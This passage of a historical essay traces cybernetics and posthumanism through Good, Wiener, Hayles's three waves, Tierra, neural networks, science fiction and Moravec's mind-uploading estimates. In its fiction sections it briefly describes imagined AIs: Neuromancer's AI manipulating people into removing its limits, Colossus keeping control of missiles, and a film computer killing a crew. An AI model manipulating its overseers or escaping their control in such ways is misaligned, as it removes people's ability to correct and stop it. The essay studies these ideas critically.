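Good was more hopeful than frightened. He opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". But he noted that "the sign is uncertain", and that if it were negative, the human race might become redundant. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle it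 once it was obsolete.

### Whether the warnings need minds to leave bodies

Wiener's 1960 essay does not use his claims that a person is a pattern and could survive being sent by telegraph. Its warning about a factory that goes on making bottles would hold even if both claims were wrong.

Good comes nearer to uploading because he wanted to learn from the brain. He estimated that with a hundred billion dollars engineers might simulate all the neurons of "a whole man", at ten dollars per neuron. But he wanted to build a new intelligence, not transfer a person into a machine, and his claim, like Turing's, was about what a machine can do. He also tied intelligence to matter, writing that memory and meaning "will need embodiment" in the machine. He meant only that the machine must store them in something physical, which is much less than Hayles means by embodiment. But he also expected the machine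 to have senses and means of acting, and to learn from reward and correction much as a child does. A critic who holds that high intelligence requires a living body has to show why such a machine would fall short.

Good, too, took the receiver into account when measuring information. Shannon's measure depends on the source, but Good also used a measure of "subjective information", −log₂ p, where p is the probability that someone gives a statement before learning that it is true. The harbour master who watched the ship go down gives the wreck a probability of 1, so the telegram reporting it brings him 0 bits. If the captain's wife had given it a probability of 1 in 1,024, the same telegram brings her 10 bits. MacKay had wanted a definition of information that distinguished between these two people, and Good's did so without a model of either mind, provided that they could put numbers on their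 expectations.

### How the histories treat the two texts

When Hayles introduces Wiener at the start of her book, she mentions neither his 1960 essay nor Good. She traces a line from Turing to Moravec, but another runs from Turing to Good. In his timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012), who writes about the dangers of AI, begins this second line in 1951, when Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

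In his introduction, Heims finds Wiener's comments on technology and society largely prophetic, but the danger he emphasises is people misusing machines for profit or war. He regrets the loss of the first edition's bluntness in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and thinks it unsurprising that a publisher in the McCarthy years preferred a less political book. Historians are good at this kind of cultural explanation, which accounts for the milder tone of the 1954 edition without implying that the blunter warnings were false.

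Journalists were already treating the fear as a symptom. In the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) traced it to the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. Wiener had himself used the apprentice as an example of someone who starts a process without knowing how to stop it. The story may well have helped make the fear popular, but whether a factory owner can halt production in time depends on the factory, wherever the fear came from.

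The newsletter Pessimists Archive places Wiener in a line of failed prophets that begins with the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted that machines would come to rule over people. Wiener gave no date, which weakens the objection. In the 1960 essay he declined even to say when a machine would play master chess, and he concluded that if people can't interrupt a machine, they had better have given it the right purpose. Decades without a catastrophe count against that conclusion only if people in that time ran machines they couldn't interrupt, gave them the wrong purpose and came to no harm.

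## 1960–1999: The three waves of cybernetics and what the scheme leaves out

Hayles divides the history of cybernetics into three periods, which she calls waves. Each wave has a central idea and machines or experiments in which people could see that idea at work.

| Wave | Central idea | Typical artefacts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945–1960 | Homeostasis | Ashby's homeostat, Shannon's maze-solving machine |
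| 1960–1980 | Reflexivity | A frog's brain wired to laboratory instruments |
| From 1980 | Virtuality | Virtual reality headsets, computer programs that evolve |

In her 1999 book, Hayles defines virtuality as "the cultural perception that material objects are interpenetrated by information patterns", a definition that *N. Katherine Hayles and Humanist Technological Posthumanism* repeats. Someone who thinks of a rose as the printout of its genes has this perception. Her 1994 article gave the period after 1980 a different central idea, emergence, the appearance of complex behaviour that nobody planned. She illustrated emergence with virtual reality in the article, and in the book she added a chapter on artificial life, the attempt to create living things by artificial means.

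### Lamps, dashboards and constellations

Hayles thought that ideas change as everyday objects do. Archaeologists find that people usually alter some features of these objects and leave others alone, so she did not want to describe the changes in cybernetics as a series of revolutions.

Seriation is a method archaeologists use to chart how an object's features replace one another. Her example is a lamp's light source, which was a wick in early lamps and is a filament in electric ones. Each feature appears on the chart as a shape like a tiger's iris, narrow when the feature is new, wide in its heyday and narrow again as it dies out. A line across the chart at 1890 crosses the wick shape where it is wide and the filament shape near its tip. At 1940, the filament shape is widening and the wick shape is tapering off.

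A skeuomorph is a feature that people keep after it has lost its function. The vinyl dashboard of Hayles's Toyota, for example, had moulded stitches that imitated sewn fabric. She saw another example at a computer graphics conference in 1993, where visitors to a "Catholic Turing Test" knelt on a bench and confessed by choosing from a video screen. She thinks that skeuomorphs make new things easier to accept. In her view, homeostasis became a skeuomorph after about 1960. Cyberneticians still referred to it, which linked their work to that of the founders, but it no longer gave them ideas for research.

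A constellation is a set of ideas that people come to regard as belonging together. Participants at the Macy conferences associated homeostasis with Shannon's definition of information and exact scientific language, and reflexivity with MacKay's definition, ambiguity and metaphor. A wave begins when a constellation forms and ends when people keep some of its ideas and replace others.

This model explains how a cybernetician in 1970 could sound like one in 1950 but mean something else. But it is hard to test. An archaeologist can count how many lamps in each layer have wicks, whereas Hayles doesn't count anything, so her chart of cybernetics records her own impressions. And because the model allows for old ideas lingering and new ones starting early, a date that doesn't fit can nearly always be explained as an overlap. A historian could test the model by counting, for each year, the papers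 that used homeostasis to explain a result and those that only mentioned it.

### The frog's eye

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian émigré who had helped edit the Macy transcripts, led the turn to reflexivity. In 1958 he founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. Müller (2008), in *Zur Geschichte der Kybernetik*, identifies it as the main home of second-order cybernetics, von Foerster's name for cybernetics applied to the people who practise it. His criticism of behaviourism illustrates this idea. Behaviourist psychologists treated an animal as a black box that gives a predictable response to a known stimulus. They might put a rat in an empty box with little to do but press a lever. According to Hayles, von Foerster argued that their experiments proved only that the experimenter had simplified his surroundings until they became predictable.

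Hayles starts this period with an experiment by a group that included two Macy regulars. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". They used microelectrodes to record how a frog's visual system responded to moving objects. It responded strongly to small, fast objects and very little to large, slow ones, which suits an animal that lives on flies. They concluded that the eye "speaks to the brain in a language already highly processed and interpreted".

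Hayles thinks this result "blows a frog-sized hole in objectivist epistemology", the view that observers can know the world as it is apart from them. If every species perceives through its own apparatus, she argues, nobody has a position outside all of them, and the experimenters should have admitted that they were looking through human eyes. Human vision is selective too, but the experimenters could tell what the frog missed only because they had independent and more complete knowledge of how big the objects were and how fast they moved. The limits of one observer are a good reason to check one instrument against another.

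### Autopoiesis

Maturana, a Chilean neuroscientist, drew a more radical conclusion from his work on colour vision in primates. It persuaded him that events in the nervous system correspond only loosely to events outside, and he came to doubt that the brain represents the world at all. With his former student Francisco Varela, he described living things as autopoietic, or self-making. In an autopoietic system, the organisation and the components produce each other. A cell, for example, makes its own membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that make it. An allopoietic system has a purpose outside itself. Hayles gives the example of her car, whose purpose is to take her to work.

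On this theory, outside events trigger an organism's responses but never cause them. The organism's own structure determines what the responses will be. The same doorbell may make one dog bark and another hide under the bed. Gaian Systems' *CCI 1.1. Introduction to the Cybernetic Countercultures Intensive* quotes Maturana recalling a 1968 lecture at Illinois in which he said that "Information does not exist" and that the notion is of no use in biology. Two years later von Foerster wrote, "The environment contains no information."

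Hayles complained in 1994 that Maturana had reduced the environment to a vague "medium". In her chapter for Hui's *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (2024), she calls this part of the theory mistaken. She points out that in Maturana and Varela's account, matter and energy enter the organism but information does not, even though feedback between an organism and its surroundings requires information to pass between them. She prefers to say that the organism transduces information, changing its form without blocking it.

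Shannon's definition supports her. Suppose a fly passes the frog in half of the trials, and one nerve fibre fires only in those trials. Someone who watches only the fibre learns each time whether there was a fly, which is one bit per trial. So the fibre carries information about the environment, regardless of how the frog interprets it. Maturana's denial is easier to defend as a claim about meaning, which Shannon deliberately left out of his definition.

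Autopoiesis also offers critics of Moravec a reason to think that a mind could not survive a change of material. For Maturana and Varela, cognition is what a living system does to keep itself going. A computer doesn't keep itself going, because people have to build it, repair it and supply it with power. But this argument works only if one accepts their definition of cognition, and it doesn't limit what a machine can do.

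### Virtual reality and artificial life

In virtual reality, the user's movements change the picture and the picture prompts her next movement, forming a feedback loop between her body and the computer. Hayles thought that headsets which shut out the room encouraged the fantasy of leaving the body. She preferred *Placeholder*, a simulation by Brenda Laurel and Rachel Strickland in which the user takes on the body of an animal, such as Crow, who flies, or Snake, who crawls and sees in infrared. *Placeholder* needed ten computers, and Hayles expected that nobody would ever sell it. She conceded that the links between any given cybernetic theory and virtual reality "may be indirect and highly mediated".

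Artificial life has a better-documented connection. As Hayles, in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, reports, Varela and Paul Bourgine traced the field back to Ashby's homeostat and to an electronic tortoise built by Grey Walter, a British researcher. Her main example is Tierra, a program that the evolutionary biologist Thomas Ray wrote because natural evolution was too slow for him. It works as follows:

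1. Ray places a single self-copying program, 80 bytes long, in a block of memory. This "ancestor" measures its own length, reserves that much space nearby and copies itself into it.
2. The system introduces errors. It flips one bit for every 10,000 instructions it executes, and copying goes wrong about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions.
3. A program finds its next section of code by searching for the inverse of a pattern, such as 0011 for 1100. If an error turns 1100 into 1110, it searches for 0001 and may run a neighbour's code instead of its own. Many such changes stop it reproducing, but a few do not, and these produce new species.
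4. Another program, the "reaper", deletes the oldest programs and those that make the most errors.

Ray left Tierra running overnight, hoping for a variation of one or two bytes. By morning it had produced a 22-byte program and "parasites" that had lost their own copying instructions and used those of other programs. Later runs produced "hyperparasites", whose code made an invading parasite use its computing time to copy the hyperparasite. In 1994 Ray proposed running Tierra on computers all over the world. Its programs could copy themselves only inside a simulated computer, because an ordinary computer would read their code as data.

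Hayles asks how anyone in the late twentieth century could believe that such code is alive, and answers that people believe it largely because of the stories they tell about it. A promotional video from the Santa Fe Institute shows the programs as solid, ant-like bodies in a landscape with lightning and a death's head. The programs have no bodies apart from their code, and the computer is only changing magnetic polarities. She is right about the video, but some of the biological vocabulary has an exact meaning. A parasite in Tierra is a program that can't reproduce without running another program's instructions, which Ray could check. He also got results he hadn't planned, whether or not the programs are alive. Such results resemble what worries people who make the technical argument, but Hayles is more interested in how people describe the results.

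### Checking the dates

Hayles dates the second wave from 1960, "when a collection of von Foerster's essays appeared under the title *Observing Systems*". Her footnote cites a second edition from 1984. In Hui's collection, she gives the correct date of 1981 and says that the book began second-order cybernetics. That would place its start a year after her second wave ends.

Von Foerster's laboratory and the frog's-eye paper are better evidence for a boundary near 1960. But in the interview that Gaian Systems quotes, Maturana remembered von Foerster in 1968 as "still speaking in those days about information" in the environment. So eight years into the period, its leading figure was still using the language of the previous one. The people and the laboratory were in place by 1960, but the ideas seem to have changed in the late 1960s.

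In Hui's collection, Hayles treats the years from 1979 to 1981 as the turning point, and her third wave is now a partnership between people, computers and the natural environment. It no longer includes virtual reality or artificial life. She is entitled to rearrange the history for a new argument, but the change suggests that other writers shouldn't treat the waves she described in 1999 as settled periods.

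A reviewer for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also faults the book for misdating the Macy conferences, which Hayles had dated correctly in her 1994 article. The mistake does not weaken her argument, but *N. Katherine Hayles and Humanist Technological Posthumanism* repeats it.

### Other ways to divide the history

In 1963 Magoroh Maruyama published an article, "The Second Cybernetics", about feedback that amplifies a deviation instead of correcting it. For example, water collects in a crack in a rock, freezes and widens the crack, and the wider crack collects more water. Hayles describes emergence in artificial life in much the same way, as small deviations that grow when a system's output returns as its input. So an idea she makes central to the period after 1980 was in print near the start of the period she assigns to reflexivity.

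Bruce Clarke and Mark Hansen, the editors of *Emergence and Embodiment* (2009), defend second-order cybernetics as an account of embodied systems. *Gaian Systems* presents von Foerster, Maturana, Varela and Gregory Bateson as practising an "organic" cybernetics, concerned with living things that have to maintain themselves. Bateson called the thinking behind the words "input" and "output" "monstrously bad". Hayles also values these writers for their attention to living bodies, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. But this history complicates the story of how information lost its body, because around 1970 some leading cyberneticians were rejecting the notion of information itself for the sake of the organism.

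Andrew Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) follows the British cyberneticians, including Grey Walter, Ashby, Stafford Beer and Gordon Pask. According to Müller, the British were more inclined than the Americans to experiment with analogue machines, which work with continuous quantities such as voltages. Pickering calls British cybernetics "non-modern", which Müller finds debatable. Ashby is hard to fit into Hayles's scheme. He built the homeostat in her first period and worked at von Foerster's laboratory in her second, and Varela and Bourgine claimed his machine as an ancestor of artificial life, which belongs to her third. His career would be continuous in a history of machines that cope with their surroundings. Hui adds that the history of cybernetics extends beyond a few American scientists to people in Chile, Poland, China and the Soviet Union, who adapted it to their own problems.

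### The missing neural networks

The IEET reviewer's larger complaint is that Hayles leaves out "the whole history of Artificial Intelligence". The reviewer also says she hardly mentions Turing, which is unfair, since her book opens with his imitation game. Leaving AI out of a history of cybernetics is partly excusable too. Müller reports that AI research began as a separate field in the mid-1950s, and that its researchers later turned against cybernetics and competed with it for money. Historians of AI have neglected cybernetics in turn. Müller notes that Margaret Boden's history runs to 1,631 pages without mentioning von Foerster or his laboratory.

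Neural networks are harder to leave out, because they began inside cybernetics. Müller says that historians agree on two papers of 1943 as the start of the field, and one of them is McCulloch and Pitts's model of the nerve cell. In this model, each input x is 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not, and the cell fires when

x₁ + x₂ + … ≥ θ

provided that no inhibiting input is active. If a cell has two inputs and θ is 2, it fires only when both are active, which gives the logical operation "and". If θ is 1, either input is enough, which gives "or". An inhibiting input to a cell that would otherwise fire gives "not". With these three operations, a network of such cells can work out any formula in Boolean logic, which is also the logic of computer circuits.

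In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a network that gave each input its own weight and adjusted the weights when it got an answer wrong. Good's 1959 lecture had perceptrons in its title. The networks in today's AI systems are far larger and adjust their weights by better methods, but they still learn by reducing their errors.

Hayles knows the beginning of this story, since she mentions McCulloch and Pitts's model of neurosis. According to an outline of her chapter on the conferences, one reason people came to equate humans with machines was that neural structures were described as flows of information. But her typical artefacts include no learning network. McCulloch and Pitts also co-wrote the frog's-eye paper, so she follows one line of their work into the second wave and drops the other.

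This weakens her conclusion, drawn from Pitts's remark about exact specification, that ambiguity and metaphor remain human. The conclusion is reasonable for machines that follow written rules. But engineers train a network on examples when they can't write out the rules, as with recognising a face, so the boundary she describes separated people from only one kind of machine. The same fact strengthens the technical argument, because engineers who haven't written a machine's rules can't consult them to predict what it will do in a new situation.

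Neural networks would also have helped her in another way. Engineers can copy a trained network's weights to a second computer, and the network will behave there as it did on the first. This is closer to uploading than copying an ordinary file is, because the weights are a pattern that the network has learned. The copy works because engineers have made both computers carry out the same operations. Moravec's proposal would have to overcome the fact that nobody designed the brain to exchange its contents with anything.

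In Hui's collection, Hayles later returns to the device Wiener used in the 1940s to try to predict how an enemy pilot would dodge anti-aircraft fire. It worked for several runs by the same pilot but not for different pilots, and Wiener lacked the computing power to improve it. Hayles says a neural network could now learn the characteristic manoeuvres of any number of pilots.

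## 1952–1995: Novels used as evidence for the history of the posthuman

Hayles sets fiction beside each of her three waves of cybernetics: Bernard Wolfe's *Limbo* beside the first, several novels by Philip K. Dick beside the second, and four novels from 1985 to 1995 beside the third. A novel in her last chapter on fiction has a learning network as its heroine, though she names no such network among the typical artefacts of cybernetics. She gives fiction this role for historical reasons, because stories spread cybernetic ideas from small groups of scientists to a wide public and novelists explored moral and social questions that scientists raised only in passing. She also has a polemical reason, since Moravec tells a story in which the mind is bound to leave the body, and she wants to answer it with stories about particular people in particular places.

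### What a novel can show

A novel in which someone moves a mind into a machine can establish that the idea was thinkable by a certain date, and the author's treatment of it may suggest whether people found it attractive or alarming. It is poor evidence of how many people held the idea, which a historian would need letters, diaries or surveys to learn. It is also no evidence that a mind can be moved into a machine, just as a ghost story from 1850 is no evidence that ghosts exist. Novels should be read cautiously even as predictions. In his afterword to *Limbo*, Wolfe wrote that anybody who "paints a picture" of a coming year is kidding, and is only dressing up something from the present or the past.

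Hayles grants that for millions of Americans virtuality, the view of the world as patterns of information, was "not even a cloud on the horizon". She thinks it matters because it is strongest where power is concentrated, for instance among Pentagon theorists who expected information technology to decide future wars. If so, the theorists' own papers are better evidence of what they took for granted than novels are.

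### Wolfe's amputees

Wolfe sets *Limbo* (1952) in 1990, after a third world war. During the war, the computer EMSIAC tried to return a neurosurgeon, Martine, to his base, where he would almost certainly have died. He tore out its cables and flew to an island in the Pacific. The islanders calm antisocial people by cutting into their brains, and Martine takes over the operations so that fewer patients die. He finds that the surgery removes sexual desire along with aggression, and creativity along with violence. He concludes that human beings are hyphenated creatures, peaceful-aggressive and creative-destructive.

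When men with atomic-powered plastic limbs land on the island, Martine goes home to see what has happened. His countrymen have decided to end war by making men unable to move. Men volunteer for amputation, and a man's rank rises with the number of limbs he gives up, so a janitor may lose one and an executive all four. Women and black people have to keep their limbs. The amputees soon got bored with lying still, and an industry grew up selling them artificial limbs stronger than the originals. At the 1990 Olympics, the eastern team unveils arms that end in guns and opens fire on the western officials. Martine also learns that the movement's scripture came from a bitter joke he once wrote about people who cut off their limbs to prevent war. His old roommate had used it as a blueprint.

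Wiener's *Cybernetics* clearly influenced Wolfe, who lists it among his sources. Hayles builds her reading on the difference between a hyphen and a circuit. A hyphen joins two things and leaves each as it was, whereas in a feedback circuit a change to one part changes the rest. She argues that Martine and Wolfe both believe in the hyphen, but that Wolfe has described a circuit. The men can remove their new limbs but not the sockets, and their whole economy now depends on the metal the limbs require.

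Anyone can check that much of the reading against the plot. Hayles goes further and finds in Wolfe's puns and drawings a recognition that he resists in his own voice. "Limbo knows more than it can say," she writes. Nothing Wolfe wrote could have counted against this interpretation, and Kubie's colleagues had the same trouble with Kubie's. Hayles cites Wolfe's resistance to the merging of men and machines as proof of anxiety, but if he had welcomed it, she could have cited him as proof of its appeal.

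Hayles is interested in EMSIAC mainly because Martine can't stop the later war by pulling out cables. EMSIAC also anticipates Wiener's bottle factory. It follows its instructions even though they would lead to a man's death, and he survives because he can reach the wires. Wolfe published this scenario, which has nothing to do with where a body ends, eight years before Wiener's essay appeared in Science.

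### Dick's androids

The novels Dick wrote between 1962 and 1966 are full of people who can't tell what is inside them from what is outside. In *The Simulacra*, a pianist named Kongrosian learns that the country's president is a machine, and he loses his mind. He draws a vase from a desk into his own body, and a pulsing organ appears in its place. Hayles compares Dick's worry about where the observer stands with that of Maturana and Varela. Their theory of autopoiesis could not have influenced these novels, because they did not publish it until the 1970s. She also points out that Dick hardly cares how anyone would build an android, and skips over the bodies that mattered so much to the two biologists.

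Her best observation concerns Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, in which the bounty hunter Deckard kills escaped androids. The androids equal or surpass people in intellect, and the authorities now define a human being by the capacity for empathy. Animals, which are nearly extinct, count as fellow creatures because they have feelings. Hayles thinks it is hardly a coincidence that the definition changed from reason to feeling once machines could reason. Dick makes the new test unreliable too. An android named Rachael sleeps with Deckard so that he will be unable to kill others like her, which suggests that she cares what happens to them. A novel can't show that real people would change the definition in this way, but historians can look for such a change whenever a machine does what only people could do before.

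It is harder to say how much of this Dick owed to cybernetics, because other things shaped his novels too. He took the word "tropism" from Wiener, who had used it for a machine that steers toward light, and applied it to his own attraction to dark-haired women. But Hayles also explains the novels by capitalism, which in Dick's worlds has produced apartment doors that won't open until the tenant pays, and by his life. His twin sister died at six weeks because their mother did not have enough milk for both babies, and he had three nervous breakdowns. E. T. A. Hoffmann had written about a man in love with an automaton in 1816, long before cybernetics.

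### Four versions of the posthuman

For the third wave, Hayles arranges four novels in two pairs and draws a question from each.

| Novel | Question |
| --- | --- |
| *Blood Music* (Greg Bear, 1985) | What if people's own cells took them over? |
| *Terminal Games* (Cole Perriman, 1994) | What if people became the cells of something else? |
| *Galatea 2.2* (Richard Powers, 1995) | What if a computer behaved like a person? |
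| *Snow Crash* (Neal Stephenson, 1992) | What if people behaved like computers? |

In *Blood Music*, a researcher makes intelligent cells and smuggles them out of his laboratory in his bloodstream. They correct his eyesight, rebuild his spine and then absorb nearly everyone in North America. A scientist named Bernard fears that the cells will steal his soul, and they tell him they have already encoded it. Later he insists that he is Bernard, and they answer that there are many Bernards. Of the four novels, this one comes closest to mind uploading, though it stores minds in living tissue.

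The villain of *Terminal Games* is Auggie, a clown on a computer network who has no single operator. Lonely users merge into him and commit murders on his behalf. The network shuts down at 5 a.m. and restarts at 8 p.m., so Auggie believes that 8 p.m. comes right after 4:59 a.m. The heroine persuades the owners to leave the network running for a few extra minutes. When 5 a.m. arrives, Auggie has to accept that the network contains him and that he did not make the world.

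In *Galatea 2.2*, a novelist trains a network called Helen for a master's examination in English. She does well until he gives her histories of war and murder to read, then refuses to continue. She returns only to sit the examination, where she writes of the human world, "I never felt at home here." Hayles corrects the narrator for calling Helen disembodied, since she runs on physical machines. But nothing in those machines corresponds to running fast or being out of breath, so Helen has to work out from words what a child learns by doing.

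In Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, a computer virus can infect people. Hackers catch it by looking at a picture of its code, and its victims babble and obey orders. Hayles takes Stephenson to mean that people are information processors underneath, and that they ought to protect consciousness and reason because these developed late and can be lost.

She compares the four novels and finds that writers tend to welcome the posthuman when their characters keep the power to act, as in *Blood Music*, and to resist it when their characters lose that power, as in *Terminal Games*. This is consistent with her complaint that Moravec kept the old liberal self and made it immortal. Other novels could contradict her finding.

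### Minds that run as software

None of the four novels depicts moving a human mind into a computer in the way Moravec proposed. Other novelists of the period did write about this, but with less enthusiasm than a history of bodiless information might lead readers to expect.

In Rudy Rucker's *Software* (1982), an old roboticist named Cobb Anderson accepts immortality from robots whose ancestors he had taught to evolve. They take his brain apart to record what is in it, and he wakes in a robot body, with his mind running on a refrigerated computer in an ice-cream truck. Rucker takes the pattern theory of the person literally, but his hero is still at the mercy of whoever controls the hardware.

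The period's best-known expression of contempt for the body is in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), whose hero, a hacker named Case, thinks of the body as "meat". Critics often treat this as the book's outlook, but Murphy argues in *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, his review of Hayles for Postmodern Culture, that they miss Gibson's ambivalence. Case could stay in a simulated paradise with a woman he loved, but he goes back to his body. The Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's personality, is bothered that nothing bothers him and asks Case to erase him when the job is over. The job is to remove the limits that people placed on an artificial intelligence, which has manipulated Case and the others into doing it. Removing those limits would be just as dangerous if Case had been fond of his body.

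In Pat Cadigan's *Synners* (1991), a video artist called Visual Mark has sockets put into his skull and abandons his body for the network. His body matters most to everyone else after he has stopped caring about it, because it has a stroke and the damage spreads through the network like a virus, striking other people who are connected.

Greg Egan came closest to writing a technical discussion. At the start of *Permutation City* (1994), a computer copy of a man named Paul Durham wakes up, decides that he can't bear it and tries to shut himself down, but finds that the original Durham has disabled the exit. The original then experiments on him, running his successive moments at odd intervals and out of order while the Copy counts aloud, and the Copy notices nothing. Egan gives his Copies simulated bodies, which answers the objection that a mind needs some body but not the objection that it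 needs a living one. A novelist can also stipulate that the Copy is conscious and feels no interruption, which a critic of uploading would dispute. Hayles discussed Egan's fiction later, in *My Mother Was a Computer*.

Scott Bukatman's *Terminal Identity* (1993) also reads this material, along with films, comics and television. "Terminal" in the title means both the end of something and the screen at which a person sits. Bukatman argues that the old idea of the self is ending and that people are forming a new one at the computer and the television. He thinks science fiction helps them get used to this change. Gibson's cyberspace, for example, turns invisible data into a city of light through which a hero can move. This resembles Hayles's example of a vinyl dashboard with moulded stitches, which also makes a new thing look like an old one. Hayles borrows Bukatman's phrase for people joined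 to a screen, such as a typist at a keyboard or a boy in a video arcade. Because Bukatman covers more media, the pattern is less likely to come from a few odd books. But his evidence is still the work of writers and directors, so he has to infer its effect on audiences.

### Traffic between novelists and researchers

Some of the influence these histories describe is documented. Wolfe and Dick both took material from Wiener, who wrote fiction himself. In 1950 he published a story as "W. Norbert" about a surgeon called to operate on a wounded gangster who had killed the surgeon's wife and maimed his child in a hit-and-run. The surgeon quietly gives him a lobotomy. Hayles thinks Wolfe may have known the story. She also says that *Neuromancer* and its sequels considerably influenced the development of virtual reality software.

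Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981), published twelve years before his essay on the singularity, has a closer tie to AI research. Its hackers meet in a shared imaginary world and fight an enemy called the Mailman, who turns out to be a government security program that someone failed to delete and that has kept growing. One of the hackers, an old woman, is moving her personality into the network so that it will outlast her body. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition. He warned against building programs that pursue goals and keep making themselves more powerful, and imagined a man who asks a genie to tell him what he wants most. His afterword thus includes both Good's intelligence explosion and Wiener's badly chosen wish.

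Minsky had been working on AI since the 1950s, so the afterword is evidence that he found the story useful for explaining a danger, not that he got the idea of the danger from it. He and Good both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer kills most of a spaceship's crew. Researchers thus helped shape the popular image of dangerous machines, which makes it harder to dismiss their warnings as ideas taken from films.

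### Whether the sample fits too well

Hayles says she selected texts "clearly influenced by the development of cybernetics". That is a sensible way to study what novelists did with the ideas, but it can't show how far the ideas spread, because it leaves out texts that cybernetics did not clearly influence.

Another historian could choose different fiction and get a different history, no less selective than Hayles's. In Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), engineers build safety rules into robots and then have to work out why the robots behave strangely. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer control of its missiles and can't get it back. A history based on these books would lead from Wiener's warning to the technical argument and hardly mention minds leaving bodies.

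Reviewers at the time had related complaints. The Village Voice's *N. Katherine Hayles’ Posthumanism* (1999) called the book "deeply insightful", but said that it gave too many pages to literary criticism and that its argument for the body went little beyond fiction. Powers can make a reader feel what Helen lacks, but Helen is a character he invented. Murphy caught some careless errors. Hayles misquotes Gibson's definition of cyberspace as a "consensual illusion" instead of a "consensual hallucination", and she says that the researcher in *Blood Music* swallows his cells, when he injects them. Neither error damages her argument, though a critic who relies on close reading should quote and summarize accurately.

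Eglash (1998) raises a more serious objection in *Cybernetics and American Youth Subculture*, writing as both an engineer and an anthropologist. He argues that interpreters can "easily lose touch with the internal logic of a particular science". As an anthropologist, he enjoys Haraway's comparison of transuranic elements with genetically altered organisms, but as an engineer he sees no connection between them. He also accuses Hayles of conflating, in a 1990 book, the uncertainty of quantum mechanics with that of chaos theory. On the usual view of quantum mechanics, nothing determines the result of a measurement in advance. In a chaotic system the result is determined, but people fail to predict it because tiny errors in their initial measurements grow.

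Eglash wrote before *How We Became Posthuman* appeared, but his objection applies to parts of it. When she explains how Helen learns, Hayles follows Powers's narrator and treats back-propagation and Hebb's rule as one method. In back-propagation, a network compares its answer with the right one and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends fire together, whether or not the answer was right. The confusion doesn't affect her point about Helen's lack of human experience, but it would matter a good deal to anyone who wanted to know what such a network will do after training.

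Insiders can get their own history wrong as well. Mathematicians commonly attributed the rise of chaos theory to cheap digital computers, but Eglash argues that several of its pioneers worked on analogue computers. He regards technical and interpretative histories as complementary. His own method also has a weakness, since he infers that cybernetics and youth culture influenced each other largely from the similar timing of their changes.

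Researchers can check some of these readings quantitatively. Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2025), in *Estranged Predictions*, tested whether science fiction blurs the categories of human, animal and machine more than other fiction does. They took 11,709 sentences containing those words from 336 works in a series of science fiction classics, and 8,972 from 700 works of general fiction. They hid the word in each sentence and collected a language model's top five predictions for it, which a second model sorted into categories. In an earlier project that inspired them, researchers hid "machine" in a Victorian writer's question about why one should say that the machine does not live, and the model's top prediction was "man". The figures below give the share of predictions that stayed in the hidden word's own category.

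| Hidden word | Science fiction | General fiction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Animal | 30.8% | 36.5% |
| Machine | 25.8% | 30.2% |

The differences for animals and machines were statistically significant, but the difference for humans was not. Guesses for "machine" were also more varied in science fiction, with Shannon's H rising from 1.74 to 1.85. So science fiction writers do put machines into sentences where a reader might expect something else. But the category of animals loosened slightly more than that of machines, which the history of cybernetics would not lead us to expect. The category of humans, which Hayles says is giving way, barely changed.

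Liu and colleagues treated every sentence as independent, but sentences from the same book tend to resemble each other, so a few novels with many robots could account for part of the result. They also pooled works from most of the twentieth century. Comparing science fiction from before and after 1948, when Wiener and Shannon published their work on cybernetics and information theory, would come closer to testing whether cybernetics changed how novelists wrote about people and machines.

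## 1978–1988: Moravec's proposal to move a mind into a computer

Hans Moravec, whose book prompted Hayles to write hers, came to mind uploading through robotics. At Stanford in the 1970s, he was trying to make a vehicle use a television camera to steer around obstacles, and his computer took several minutes to process each picture. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he estimated that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match people at seeing, hearing and common sense. He expected faster computers to overtake humanity. In a 1978 version of the essay, he described an operation that would move a person's mind into a computer, so that people could keep up. The operation became famous after he included it in *Mind Children* (1988).

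### How much computing a brain does

To estimate the brain's power, Moravec began with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because it was the part of the nervous system that researchers understood best. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, gives the calculation:

1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, ten times a second. Each reports on one small patch of the image.
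2. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out one such signal. The retina therefore does the work of 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or 1 billion, instructions a second.
3. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec would have got 1 trillion if he had gone by neurons alone, and 100 trillion if he had gone by volume alone. He found that the cost of computing fell by a factor of 1,000 every twenty years. At that rate, a hundredfold error moves the date by only about thirteen years.

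Moravec revised his estimates and dates several times:

| Year | Power of the brain | When computers would match it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 1 trillion operations a second | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| 1978 | 40 trillion bits a second | In about ten years, for a million dollars |
| 1988 | 10 trillion instructions a second | Supercomputers in a little over twenty years, personal computers in forty |
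| 1998 | 100 trillion operations a second | Cheap machines in the 2020s |

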